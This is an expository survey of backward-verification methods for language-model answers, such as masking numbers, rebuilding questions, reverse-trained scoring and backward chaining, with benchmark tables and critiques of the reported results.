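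A wrong answer can lead back to almost the right number, so accepting near matches is risky, though a small allowance for rounding probably does no harm. In one of the ProCo examples, a man spends 3,500 rupees a month and saves 12.5% of his income, so his income is 4,000 rupees. The model instead added 12.5% to the 3,500 and answered 3,937.50. With that income, he would spend about 3,445 rupees, which is less than 2% below the hidden 3,500. A check with a 2% tolerance would have accepted the wrong answer.

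Names and titles are harder to check than numbers. If a question asks who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*, the right answer is B. Traven. But when ProCo hides the title and asks what B. Traven wrote, the model may reply *The Death Ship*, which is also correct, and an exact comparison with the hidden title would then reject the right author.

ProCo handles this by asking the model whether the recovered title could also be a valid answer to the masked question if the hidden title is one. The model's output was yes in this case because B. Traven wrote both books.

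However, the wording makes it easier for a wrong author to pass. Suppose the candidate were Ernest Hemingway and the model recovered *The Old Man and the Sea*. The question would then include the assumption that *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* is a valid answer to what Hemingway wrote. If the model accepts that assumption, it could easily accept *The Old Man and the Sea* as well. Catching the error would require rejecting the assumption, which depends on correctly answering the original question of who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*.

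In FOBAR, Jiang and colleagues avoid open-ended replies by giving the model a choice. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of "Whitney Erika Tj Benito", which gives "yajo". Many words end in "a", and the model couldn't recover "Erika" from the answer alone. So they ask the model whether the missing word is "Erika" or "Dqhjz", which is "Erika" with every letter moved back one place in the alphabet. Only "Erika" fits an answer whose second letter is "a". But a model could also pick it because the other words are mostly names and "Dqhjz" is gibberish, in which case the check would not test the answer.

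### Counting the cost

The number of times FOBAR runs the model on a question is

runs = forward samples + candidates × numbers × backward samples

With GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, Jiang and colleagues used 10 forward samples per question and 8 backward samples for each combination of candidate answer and number. The cafeteria problem therefore takes 58 runs, 48 of them backward. The number of runs rises quickly when the forward samples give many different answers. A question with five candidates and four numbers would need 160 backward runs.

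Jiang and colleagues call the additional computation negligible, but they mean only the arithmetic on the shares, not the model runs. They found that accuracy soon levels off as the number of backward samples grows, although four or fewer were too few. A developer could also skip the check when all the forward samples agree, because with only one candidate it can't change the result.

The table compares the methods on a question with three numbers, in the case where sampling produces two different answers. It leaves out the short follow-up prompts that some methods use to extract the final number.

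| Method | What it hides | After a mismatch | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | Every number in turn | The candidate scores lower | 5 samples + 2 rewrites + 60 checks = 67 |
| FOBAR | Every number in turn | The candidate scores lower | 10 samples + 48 checks = 58 |
| Progressive Rectification Prompting | One number at random | The model tries again | At most 11 |
| ProCo | One number from the most relevant sentence | The model tries again | At most 7 |

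ProCo often needs fewer than seven because it stops as soon as an answer passes. On WebQ, a set of factual questions, Wu and colleagues let it run for up to five rounds and counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The average per question fell from 432 in the first round to 59 in the fifth as fewer questions remained. The total was 1,368 tokens, compared with 3,446 for a method that repeatedly tells the model to find mistakes in its answer.

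FOBAR's 48 checks don't depend on one another, so they can all run at the same time once the candidates are in. ProCo has to finish each check before starting the next step, because the result determines whether another answer is needed, so it may not finish sooner even with fewer runs.

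## How is the whole question rebuilt from an answer or its reasoning?

A model that has to rebuild the whole question has only the answer or the solution to work from, whereas a check that hides one number leaves the rest of the question visible. The answer alone rarely contains enough information to rebuild the question.

Suppose each of the three numbers in the cafeteria problem could be any whole number from 1 to 99. There are 970,299 combinations but at most 295 different results, so an average result fits more than 3,000 combinations. The model would also have to infer that the question was about apples. A yes-or-no answer helps even less, because it only divides all possible questions into two groups.

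Information theory puts a limit on this. If H is uncertainty measured in bits (roughly, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle something), then

H(question | answer) ≥ H(question) − H(answer)

The left side is the average uncertainty about the question that remains for someone who knows the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so it removes at most one bit of uncertainty on average, however good the model is.

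A written solution usually repeats facts from the question. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice test where the answer is A. The question can't be rebuilt from that letter alone, but the reasoning before it includes the statement that people can go to church to hear testimony about how spirituality changes lives. From this, a small model wrote a question asking what to do to hear such testimony.

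A model can also reconstruct some questions from a short answer if it knows what kind of question to expect. Given "Paris" and a few sample questions about capitals, it can work out that the question was about France. So checking a fact sometimes requires only the answer, while checking mathematics requires the full solution.

### RCoT: comparing one condition at a time

Xue and colleagues illustrate RCoT with a question about Lana, who has 72 nickels and puts them in stacks of 8. She can make 9 stacks. ChatGPT put 5 in each stack, perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents, and rounded the result of 14.4 down to 14. The check then goes as follows:

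1. The model reads the solution without the original question and writes a question that could have led to it. In this case, Lana has 72 nickels and wants to stack them in piles of 5.
2. The model splits both questions into lists of conditions and leaves out any that don't affect the calculation. The original list has 72 nickels and stacks of 8, and the rebuilt list has 72 nickels and piles of 5.
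3. For each original condition, the model decides whether it follows from the rebuilt list and gives a reason. The stacks of 8 don't follow.
4. The model does the same in the other direction. The piles of 5 don't follow from the original list.
5. The model compares what the two questions ask for. Both ask for the number of stacks.
6. A template turns the differences into feedback, which lists the conditions that the solution ignored and the wrong ones that it used. After reading this feedback, ChatGPT divided 72 by 8 and answered 9.

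Lists of m and n conditions need m + n of these decisions. (The paper gives the number as mn, but its prompt compares each condition with the whole of the other list.)

RCoT checks for three faults. One is an overlooked condition, which appears in the original question but not in the rebuilt one. In one example, Mary has 2 plants on each of 40 window ledges, has just received 18 more, and will give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT left out the 18 new plants and answered 40 instead of 58, and the rebuilt question left them out too.

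An invented condition appears in the rebuilt question but not in the original. In one problem, Kelly has 22 games and wants to end up with 140, so she needs 118 more. ChatGPT's solution had her aiming for 162, and the rebuilt question stated that she wanted 140 more games than she had. If a solution swaps one number for another, as in the nickels problem, the error shows up as both an overlooked condition and an invented one.

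A model can get a question's conditions right but its goal wrong. In one problem, a mailman has to deliver 4 pieces of junk mail to each house in 81 blocks of 12 houses, and the question is how many pieces he should deliver in each block. The answer is 48. ChatGPT worked out the total for all 81 blocks, 3,888, and the rebuilt question asked for that total.

Comparing the conditions separately takes many steps, but a looser comparison can miss an important difference. In another example, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and the original question asks how many groups of 3 she can make from the eggs. The answer is 3. The rebuilt question has the same objects and numbers but asks how many groups of 3 she can make from all the items, so its answer is 45.

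When the model compared the two questions as a whole, it found only a difference in presentation. But when it checked whether "Group items into sets of 3" followed from the original conditions, it answered no, because Rebecca wanted to group only the eggs. Comparing the questions as a whole led to so many mistakes that ChatGPT was less accurate with this check than with none.

Irrelevant conditions have to be left out because a correct solution may never mention them. A solution to the problem about Dana's weekend wages doesn't need her Friday hours, so they would be missing from the rebuilt question and look like an overlooked condition. But the solver may already have treated a relevant condition as irrelevant. If ChatGPT ignored Mary's 18 new plants for this reason, it might also leave them off the list of conditions, and the check would miss the error.

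Finding a difference doesn't guarantee a better answer. One question describes a series of 11 books and 17 movies, and a person who has read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies. It asks how many more movies the person has watched than books they have read. The expected answer is 14, but ChatGPT changed the 21 to 17, because nobody could watch 21 out of 17 movies, and answered 10. In the rebuilt question, the person owned 21 movies and had watched 17. RCoT flagged the ownership but not the 17, and ChatGPT answered 10 again.

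Rebuilding the question is also a poor way to find arithmetic mistakes, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. If a solution divides 72 by 8 and gets 8, the question rebuilt from it still has 72 nickels in stacks of 8. Masking the 72 would expose the error, because 8 stacks of 8 make only 64.

### Reducing the comparison to one score

A program can also measure the similarity of two questions with a formula. Kim and Yoon do this in CCQA, a method for small language models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). CCQA samples five solutions and takes a vote. If no answer gets at least three votes, a separate model rebuilds a question from each solution, and the solution with the highest score wins:

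score = 0.4 × BLEU + 0.6 × cosine similarity

BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. For the cosine similarity, an embedding model turns each question into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and it equals 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. Kim and Yoon chose the weights by trying different combinations on reasoning tests.

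Word overlap can be higher for a wrong question than for a correct one. The original question about Lana has 22 words, including "stacks with 8 in each stack." Changing the 8 to a 5 keeps 21 of them, a 95% overlap. A correct paraphrase shares only 13 of 22 words, or 59%. In it, Lana "has 72 extra nickels and wants to stack them in piles of 8," and the question is "How many stacks of nickels can she make?"

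Embeddings are better at recognizing paraphrases, but changing a single digit may barely change the vector for a whole question. RCoT avoids this problem by checking each number within the condition that contains it, but it then depends on the model's judgment.

The model that writes the question also matters. Kim and Yoon found that the small models they tried couldn't reliably reconstruct questions. Given a solution about selling eggs, a model with a billion parameters commented on the type of subtraction problem instead of writing the question. They instead trained Flan-T5, a model with about 250 million parameters, on question-and-answer pairs with the answer first.

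That training may make the check miss mistakes. In one example, a solution confuses the weights of Marco's and his father's strawberries with the weights of the people themselves, and subtracts the father's weight from a total to get Marco's. Flan-T5 still rebuilt a sensible question about Marco's strawberries. This did no harm because the answer of 19 pounds was right, but a model that corrects such confusion when it rebuilds the question could also hide a real mistake.

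On GSM8K, the vote produced no majority for 36% of the questions, averaged over eight models. Choosing by similarity raised accuracy on these questions from 19.2% to 22.1%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the corresponding accuracy rose from 26.5% to 28.7%.

The largest gain, from 36.9% to 48.0%, was on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, but it affected only about 6% of them. Five votes between yes and no always produce a majority, so the method should have been needed only when some replies contained no usable answer. The gain may come mostly from avoiding those replies.

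### Rebuilding factual questions from answers

In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) used rebuilt questions to detect hallucinations, false or unfounded statements that a model presents as fact. They asked models for the cast of a film, the author and publication year of a book, or the capital of a country.

The original prompt contains a few sample questions with answers. The program reverses each pair so the answer comes first, then adds the candidate answer at the end, so that the model continues the pattern by writing a question. The program runs this reversed prompt five times, with slightly more randomness each time to avoid getting the same question repeatedly. It flags the candidate as a hallucination if the average cosine similarity between the generated questions and the original question is below 0.91.

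The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SelfCheckGPT is a forward check that compares an answer with other sampled answers to the same question. The scores in the last column come from comparing the original question directly with the answer, using the same embedding model.

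| Answers | Same model rebuilds | Three models rebuild | SelfCheckGPT | No rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2 7B, books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Llama-2 13B, books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |

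For the Llama models, most of the advantage over SelfCheckGPT came from using three models to rebuild the question. Yehuda and colleagues found that a model that had invented an answer could sometimes turn it back into the original question, and that using several models reduced this problem. The capitals are a less useful test because, for Llama-2 7B, comparing the question directly with the answer already scored 0.950, and having the same model rebuild the question raised this only to 0.959.

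The film results also depend on a strict definition of a hallucination. A cast list counted as a hallucination if the names it shared with the reference list made up less than 80% of all the names on either list. The reference list for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so a reply with ten correct actors and no mistakes would score 38% and count as a hallucination. The check would probably pass that reply, because the ten names would easily identify the film. Yehuda and colleagues describe a similar problem with a list that is correct except for one invented actor, because it still leads back to the right film.

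A correct answer can also fail because it fits several questions, for example when an author such as B. Traven published two books in the same year.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested InterrogateLLM on eight newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with tests that included mathematics and programming as well as facts. InterrogateLLM's average AUC for each model was between 0.71 and 0.74, the best result among the methods that need no training. This was only about 0.01 to 0.02 above semantic entropy, a forward check that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. A detector that Deng and colleagues trained on the internal activity of other models scored about 0.8.

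Their test may have disadvantaged InterrogateLLM, because they counted "I don't know" as a truthful reply. No model could rebuild a question from that, so the check would tend to flag that reply.

### LEDOM: scoring the question without writing it

Because the original question is already available, a program can give a model a solution and calculate how probable that question is, instead of having the model write a new one. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) describes two ways to do this. One gives an ordinary model the answer first and then scores the question, and the other uses a model trained on reversed text.

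Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM from scratch on 435 billion tokens in reverse order, so that it predicts each token from those that come after it. Its larger version has 7 billion parameters. For a question x with T tokens and a solution y, the backward score is

P_B(x | y) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, ..., x_T, y)

This multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the question, starting from the last one. The combined score multiplies this by the solution's forward probability, with λ again setting the weight of the backward part:

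score(x, y) = P_F(y | x)^(1−λ) × P_B(x | y)^λ

In one example, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When she is 40% of the way through, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. The total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. The solution with the highest forward score resumed the download where it had stopped, added a second restart and got 140. A solution that got 160 had a better combined score.

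A solution that resumes the download should make the words "from the beginning" less probable than a solution that restarts it would. Words that are equally probable given either solution, such as Carla's name, don't affect the ranking.

LEDOM doesn't have to be good at solving problems to score solutions. Before any special training in mathematics, it solved 1.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 16.8% for a forward model of the same size trained on the same text. Yin and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mathematics examples before using it as a checker.

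They tested it on solutions from three models that specialize in mathematics, using the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and problems from the easier 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The figures are percentages of correct answers. "No sampling" means the solver always picks the most likely token.

| Solver and test | No sampling | Random sample | Best combined score |
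|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, AIME | 10.0 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeekMath, AMC | 12.5 | 18.6 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath, AIME | 16.7 | 11.3 | 23.3 |
| QwenMath, AMC | 55.0 | 48.3 | 57.5 |
| OpenMath2, AIME | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| OpenMath2, AMC | 40.0 | 24.8 | 40.0 |

The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, so the gains over no sampling amount to one or two extra problems. DeepSeekMath improved more on AMC, but OpenMath2 didn't improve there at all.

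The bigger problem is that Yin and colleagues didn't compare the method with a majority vote or with choosing the solution that has the highest forward probability. The combined score includes that forward probability, so we can't tell from these results how much LEDOM contributed. The paper also gives the number of sampled solutions as 64 with the results but as 4 in an appendix.

LEDOM can also score a solution while the forward model is still writing it. The program keeps four partial solutions and has the forward model write three possible next steps for each. It then calculates a combined score for each of the 12 and keeps the best four. This repeats until the solutions reach a final answer.

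With OpenMath2, the step-by-step version raised the AMC score from 40.0% to 42.5% but lowered the AIME score from 16.7% to 6.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that this version discards some promising solutions too early. This seems plausible, since the first few steps of a correct solution may not use every condition, and the unused conditions would be hard to predict from those steps.

### Choosing what the checker sees

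The methods need different access to the model and produce different kinds of output.

| Method | What the checker sees | How it compares | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCoT | The full solution | Condition by condition, using the model's judgment | A list of differences |
| CCQA | The full solution | Word overlap and embeddings | A ranking of solutions |
| InterrogateLLM | The answer | Embeddings | A score and a warning |
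| LEDOM | The full solution and the original question | Token probabilities | A ranking of solutions |

RCoT and InterrogateLLM can work with a model that returns only text. LEDOM's combined score also requires the forward model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. The score avoids errors in writing a new question and the difficulty of comparing two differently worded questions. But a single probability doesn't identify which condition a solution missed, so a developer who wants the model to correct its work would still need something like RCoT's list.

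## How does backward chaining test a conclusion against its premises?

Backward chaining, which looks for the rules and facts that would establish a conclusion, suits answers that contain no number to hide, such as "yes, Eric is nice". Take these five sentences, simplified from an example by Kazemi and colleagues:

1. Eric is big, young and cold.
2. Big, red, young people are nice.
3. Big, rough, cold people are red.
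4. Round, cold people are rough.
5. Cold, young people are rough.

To test whether Eric is nice, a program first looks for a fact that answers this directly. There isn't one, so it looks for a rule that ends in "nice" and finds sentence 2. The rule's conditions, big, red and young, become the new goals. The program finds big and young in sentence 1. To prove red, it uses sentence 3, which requires Eric to be big, rough and cold, and only rough still has to be proved.

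Two rules could show that Eric is rough. Sentence 4 requires him to be round, but no fact or rule makes him round, so the program goes back and tries sentence 5, which requires him to be cold and young. He is both, so he is rough, therefore red, and therefore nice.

If sentence 1 left out that Eric is young, the search would fail, and the program could report the missing premise. A solver that still answered yes would have relied on something not in the text.

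Backward chaining checks whether the premises support the answer, rather than whether the answer leads back to the question, as reconstruction does. Given a rule that cold people are nice, "Eric is nice" doesn't imply that Eric is cold, since he could be nice for another reason. Backward chaining doesn't need that inference because it can look up in the premises whether he is cold. The rules therefore don't have to be one-to-one, and irrelevant facts about other people don't cause false alarms.

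The drawback of backward chaining is that someone has to write the rules down. Logic puzzles state their rules, but a word problem about apples in a cafeteria doesn't state the arithmetic needed to solve it.

### LAMBADA: four small tasks

A traditional logic program needs its rules in a fixed notation, and can't use a sentence like "Most round and cold people are often rough." In LAMBADA, an ordinary program directs the search and a language model handles the sentences. The model has four tasks, and a few worked examples show it how to do each one:

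- **Fact Check** finds the fact most relevant to the goal and decides whether it proves the goal, disproves it or does neither. If it does neither, the model tries one more fact.
- **Rule Selection** identifies what each rule concludes and picks the rules whose conclusions match the goal.
- **Goal Decomposition** turns the conditions of a chosen rule into new goals.
- **Sign Agreement** compares the rule's conclusion with the goal. If sentence 2 ended in "not nice", meeting its conditions would disprove that Eric is nice.

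The program tries shorter rules first because they usually have fewer conditions. It abandons any path that leads back to a goal it is already trying to prove, and it stops after a set number of layers of rules.

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with PaLM on three sets of puzzles. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting and with Selection-Inference, a forward method in which the model repeatedly picks facts and rules and draws a new conclusion from them. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

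| Puzzles | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, no rules needed | 77 | 97 | 98 |
| ProofWriter, up to five steps | 50 | 46 | 72 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 70 | 45 | 96 |
| ParaRules, reworded by people | 60 | Not tested | 86 |

Forward search gets harder with each step because every new conclusion gives the model more to choose from. In PrOntoQA problems where Selection-Inference failed to find a proof, 53% of its first steps belonged to the correct proof, but only 31% of its fifth steps did.

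Chain of thought did much better on ProofWriter when the researchers removed the statements that could be neither proved nor disproved. They then read 50 of its correct answers to the deepest problems and found that only 28% had a valid proof, compared with 94% for LAMBADA. The most common fault was an invented fact or rule. In one case, the model had to decide whether a bear liked a cow, and it asserted that this was one of the given facts. The conclusion was correct, but proving it took two rules.

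*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives a similar example, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right conclusion even though two of its steps used unsupported information and another contradicted the premises. LAMBADA searches for its own proof, so it could accept such an answer, or even a lucky guess, if the premises support the conclusion.

LAMBADA ran the model about 3 times per ProofWriter problem when no rules were needed and 19 times at the greatest depth. Selection-Inference needed 28 and 219 runs in the same two cases, while chain of thought needs only one. In *SymBa*, Lee and Hwang (2024) reported that running 300 ProofWriter problems on GPT-4 Turbo took 37 minutes and cost $8 with chain of thought, but took almost 24 hours and cost $222 with LAMBADA.

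Having the model write the whole proof backward in one reply would take less compute. Kazemi and colleagues tried this and got about as many correct answers as with forward chain of thought, but the proofs were considerably worse. So LAMBADA's advantage seems to come from having a program manage the search, not just from working backward.

### Keeping track of "someone"

LAMBADA can also accept a bad proof. In an example from Lee and Hwang, Charlie is cold if someone is both young and round. Alan is young, and Bob is young and round. LAMBADA checks the two conditions separately, so it could use Alan for "young" and Bob for "round". The conclusion is still right because Bob meets both conditions. If Bob weren't young, the same proof would pass even though the conclusion wouldn't follow.

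In a test on family relationships, LAMBADA set out to show that Danielle was Harry's niece. It established that Danielle was Dale's daughter and that Harry was Kenneth's brother. The proof works only if Dale and Kenneth are the same person.

In Lee and Hwang's own system, SymBa, a logic solver runs the search and makes sure that "someone" refers to the same person throughout. When the solver gets stuck, the language model finds a relevant fact or rule and translates it into logical notation. SymBa got 79.8% of the ProofWriter problems right, compared with 69.7% for LAMBADA, and used less than a seventh of the tokens. The solver's proofs are valid if the translations are accurate, but it has no way of knowing whether they are. (Translation is a problem for checks on formal mathematics too.)

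### Translating only the clear sentences

*From Hypothesis to Premises* measures how much translation can reduce accuracy. When GPT-4 translated whole problems and a solver did the reasoning, accuracy was 91% on ProntoQA, which uses simple templates, but only 43% on AR-LSAT, which uses analytical problems from a law school admission test.

The paper's own method, Hypothesis-driven Backward Logical Reasoning (HBLR), translates only the sentences that a filter selects for their clear logical structure, such as "if" and "then". The model then compares each translation with the original and keeps the English if it isn't confident that the two mean the same thing. With GPT-4, an average of 16% of the text stayed in English, ranging from 3% on LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles, to 37% on AR-LSAT.

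Even the paper's illustration contains a mistranslation. The original rule is that if it might rain on a given day and I need to go out, I will take an umbrella. The translation is

∀d (WillRain(d) ∧ GoingOut(d) → TakeUmbrella(d))

This means that on every day d, if it will rain and I am going out, I will take an umbrella. But the forecast establishes only that it might rain, so the conclusion no longer strictly follows. A language model may overlook the difference, but an exact solver would find no proof.

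After translation, the model reasons backward from the assumed conclusion until it finds support, finds a contradiction, or reaches a step limit. A further check looks for faulty steps and rewrites them.

The table shows the percentages of correct answers. The forward version checks steps as HBLR does but reasons from the premises to the conclusion. FOLIO is a set of logic problems with more natural wording, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from early 2025.

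| Dataset | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, forward version | GPT-4, HBLR | DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought | DeepSeek-R1, HBLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 94.8 | 95.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| FOLIO | 72.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 99.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 38.9 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 86.5 |

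The comparison with the forward version comes closest to isolating the direction of reasoning, and working backward added almost 6 points on average. Selective translation also helped. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points when the model translated everything and 7.2 points when it translated nothing. On most datasets, HBLR's lead over chain of thought was smaller with DeepSeek-R1 than with GPT-4, so some of the benefit may disappear as models improve.

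Assuming the conclusion is risky, though. Suppose we know that rain makes the street wet and that the street is wet, and we want to test the claim that it rained. If the model assumes rain, it can derive a wet street, which agrees with the premises. But a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Ordinary backward chaining would look for premises that establish rain and find none. HBLR's published algorithm returns "true" if a derived statement supports either the premises or the assumption, which doesn't clearly rule out this mistake. Deriving a contradiction is safer evidence, because the assumption must be false if the premises are true and the reasoning is valid.

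*Prove What You Can* (2026) has the model list the premises or earlier steps that support each step of its proof. A program then checks that each listed item exists and that the proof isn't circular. This prevents the model from citing its own conclusion as support, but a step can still cite real premises that don't imply it.

### Planning backward from a goal

Working backward is easier when few paths lead to the goal. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. The robot could start in many directions, but its route has to end with the hallway. If the hallway were at the start instead, planning forward would be easier.

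They tested this mainly with GPT-4o, on finding the shortest path through a network of numbered points, transforming one list of numbers into another, and rearranging colored blocks. On the networks, they counted how many steps a standard search program needed from each end. GPT-4o generally did better in whichever direction took the program fewer steps, but was worse at planning backward overall. They suspect this is because models write from left to right and are trained mostly on forward reasoning.

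The remedy is to swap the start and the goal, have the model plan forward in the swapped problem, and then reverse the plan. Each action has to be reversed too, so "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red". The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten settings, with up to six attempts per problem. Each connection in a one-way network can be used in only one direction.

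| Problem | Forward | Backward | Swapped | Forward and backward | Forward and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way network, 12 points | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| One-way network, 12 points | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| One-way network, 10 points, more connections | 69.5 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 68.5 | 86.5 |
| Colored blocks | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 48.5 |

Swapping removes most of the disadvantage of planning backward, but it can introduce errors. In a one-way network, the model has to reverse every connection and sometimes gets one wrong. In the block problems, the goal may specify the position of only some blocks, so the model has to invent positions for the rest before it can start from the goal.

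The mixed methods are more relevant to verification. On the 12-point one-way network, backward planning succeeded only 29% of the time, yet mixing it with forward planning raised the success rate from 62.5% to 76% with the same number of attempts. The improvement therefore didn't come from extra sampling. It suggests that the two directions produce different mistakes, which backward checks need in order to work. But mixing in ordinary backward plans made the block results worse, so a second direction doesn't help if its plans are poor enough.

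The model also has to recognize a good plan. In a network problem, it checks that every connection in each proposed path exists, then picks the shortest valid path. It checks the path forward even when it found the path by working backward. On the block problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo approved every plan it produced, so it always submitted its first attempt and almost never succeeded. More capable models made fewer checking mistakes.

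### What a failed search means

When LAMBADA returned "proved" or "disproved", it was usually right. It more often erred by returning "unknown" for a statement that had a proof. Rule Selection was the least accurate of the four tasks, and if the model overlooks the only rule that leads to the goal, the program can't find the proof. LAMBADA would therefore tend to give false alarms if it were used to check another model's answers.

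Lee and Hwang's results show the same pattern. LAMBADA was right on 98.2% of the statements that had no proof either way, but on only 73.2% of those with a proof that didn't involve negation. It scored just 4.7% when the proof involved a "not", which its handling of rules doesn't fully support. (These figures average to about 62%, not the 69.7% that the paper gives overall, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

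The depth limit can also cause the search to miss a proof. Showing that Eric is nice takes three layers of rules, from nice to red to rough to the stated facts, so a search limited to two layers would return "unknown".

A claim may be true even if a perfect search finds no proof. Nothing in the five sentences makes Eric round, but he could be. In some puzzles, the solver must treat anything unprovable as false, just as people assume there is no 3:15 train if the timetable doesn't list one. Without that convention, the solver can show that a claim is false only by proving its opposite. *Prove What You Can* has the model set out what it would need to prove the claim and what it would need to disprove it.

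A failed condition can refute a claim if the condition is necessary for the claim to be true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses this idea to assess work by AI agents, splitting a claim into conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a successful program repair might require that the reported bug is gone and that there are no new defects. Finding a new defect would then show that the repair failed. By contrast, showing that Eric isn't round would not refute the claim that he is rough, because he would still be rough by sentence 5.

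## How well do language models solve reversed problems?

A check that hides a number in the question can accept a right answer only if the model recovers the number from that answer. A model's accuracy on reversed problems, when given the correct answer, is therefore the share of right answers that would pass a single check; the rest would be wrongly rejected. This share was very low for the models of 2023 and has risen a great deal since, though unevenly.

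### Filling in the blank in 2023

Deb, Oza and colleagues ran an early test in *Fill in the Blank* (2023). They took three sets of arithmetic word problems, replaced the second number in each question with a blank, supplied the correct answer and asked for the missing number. The prompt included eight worked examples of the reversed task. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of correct replies to the original questions, then to the reversed ones.

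| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | PaLM-2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 → 38.6 | 58.4 → 10.8 | 60.5 → 15.2 | 37.0 → 6.8 |
| SVAMP | 90.5 → 43.9 | 79.1 → 20.4 | 73.7 → 11.2 | 70.3 → 20.3 |
| MultiArith | 97.8 → 54.8 | 97.0 → 14.5 | 95.7 → 6.3 | 89.2 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, a check that hid one number and used GPT-4 would have rejected 61% of right answers. With a checker like this, it makes much more sense to rank the candidate answers, as Self-Verification and FOBAR do, than to reject every answer that fails.

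The wording of the problems caused part of the difficulty. When GPT-3.5-Turbo first rewrote the problem as a statement containing x and then solved for x, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith. Rewriting it as an ordinary question without an x raised accuracy on GSM8K only to 19.7%. Deb and colleagues then combined three prompting methods, ran each three times, and had the model check the resulting numbers by putting them back into the question. Accuracy reached 65.3%, higher than the model's score on the original questions, but this took nine attempts per question instead of one.

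*MetaMath* (2023) reports a similar weakness in models with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,270 reversed GSM8K problems. It connects this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that require "B is A". The comparison is fairly loose, because the reversal curse involves recalling facts from training, whereas a reversed word problem states all the facts the model needs.

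Some of the blanks could be filled in without the answer. Deb and colleagues read 50 problems that their strongest method got wrong and found ten in which the rest of the question revealed the hidden number. In one, Ian cuts a board into an unknown number of pieces, but the question mentions "the longer piece" and "the shorter piece", so there must be two. A better model would fill in 2 whatever candidate answer it received, so backward verification would accept wrong answers too.

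Hiding a whole phrase caused a different problem, because the model could fill the gap by restating the answer. For example, one question says that a football team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, and asks how many it won. The answer is 15. When the phrase about winning 8 more was hidden, the model filled the gap with "They won 15 games", which is consistent with the answer but only repeats it. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced an acceptable phrase for 22 of 100 questions, and 14 of those 22 phrases only restated the answer.

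### Writing a question for an answer

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models just an answer and asked for any question that had it as its only answer. They also tested the models on ordinary questions with the same kinds of answer.

When the answer was a whole number from 100 to 999, the models were far worse at writing a question to match it than at answering questions. The gap was more than 80 percentage points for some Llama 3 and Command R models. When asked for a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" When asked that question separately, it correctly answered 77.

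The models could have produced a valid question every time by writing simple ones, such as "What is 487 plus 1?" Balepur and colleagues read a sample of the faulty questions and found that many took several steps to solve, while the valid ones usually needed a single calculation or a fact, such as the number of days in a leap year. They suspect that training on human preferences led the models to write complicated questions, because people may favor a complicated reply even if it is wrong.

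Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors either. Claude Opus wrote an invalid question and then answered it correctly in 33% of cases. Given "127 countries", it asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and then correctly answered 188. Methods that rebuild a whole question could add an easy check by solving the rebuilt question to see whether it gives the candidate answer. If it doesn't, the error may be in the reconstruction rather than the solution.

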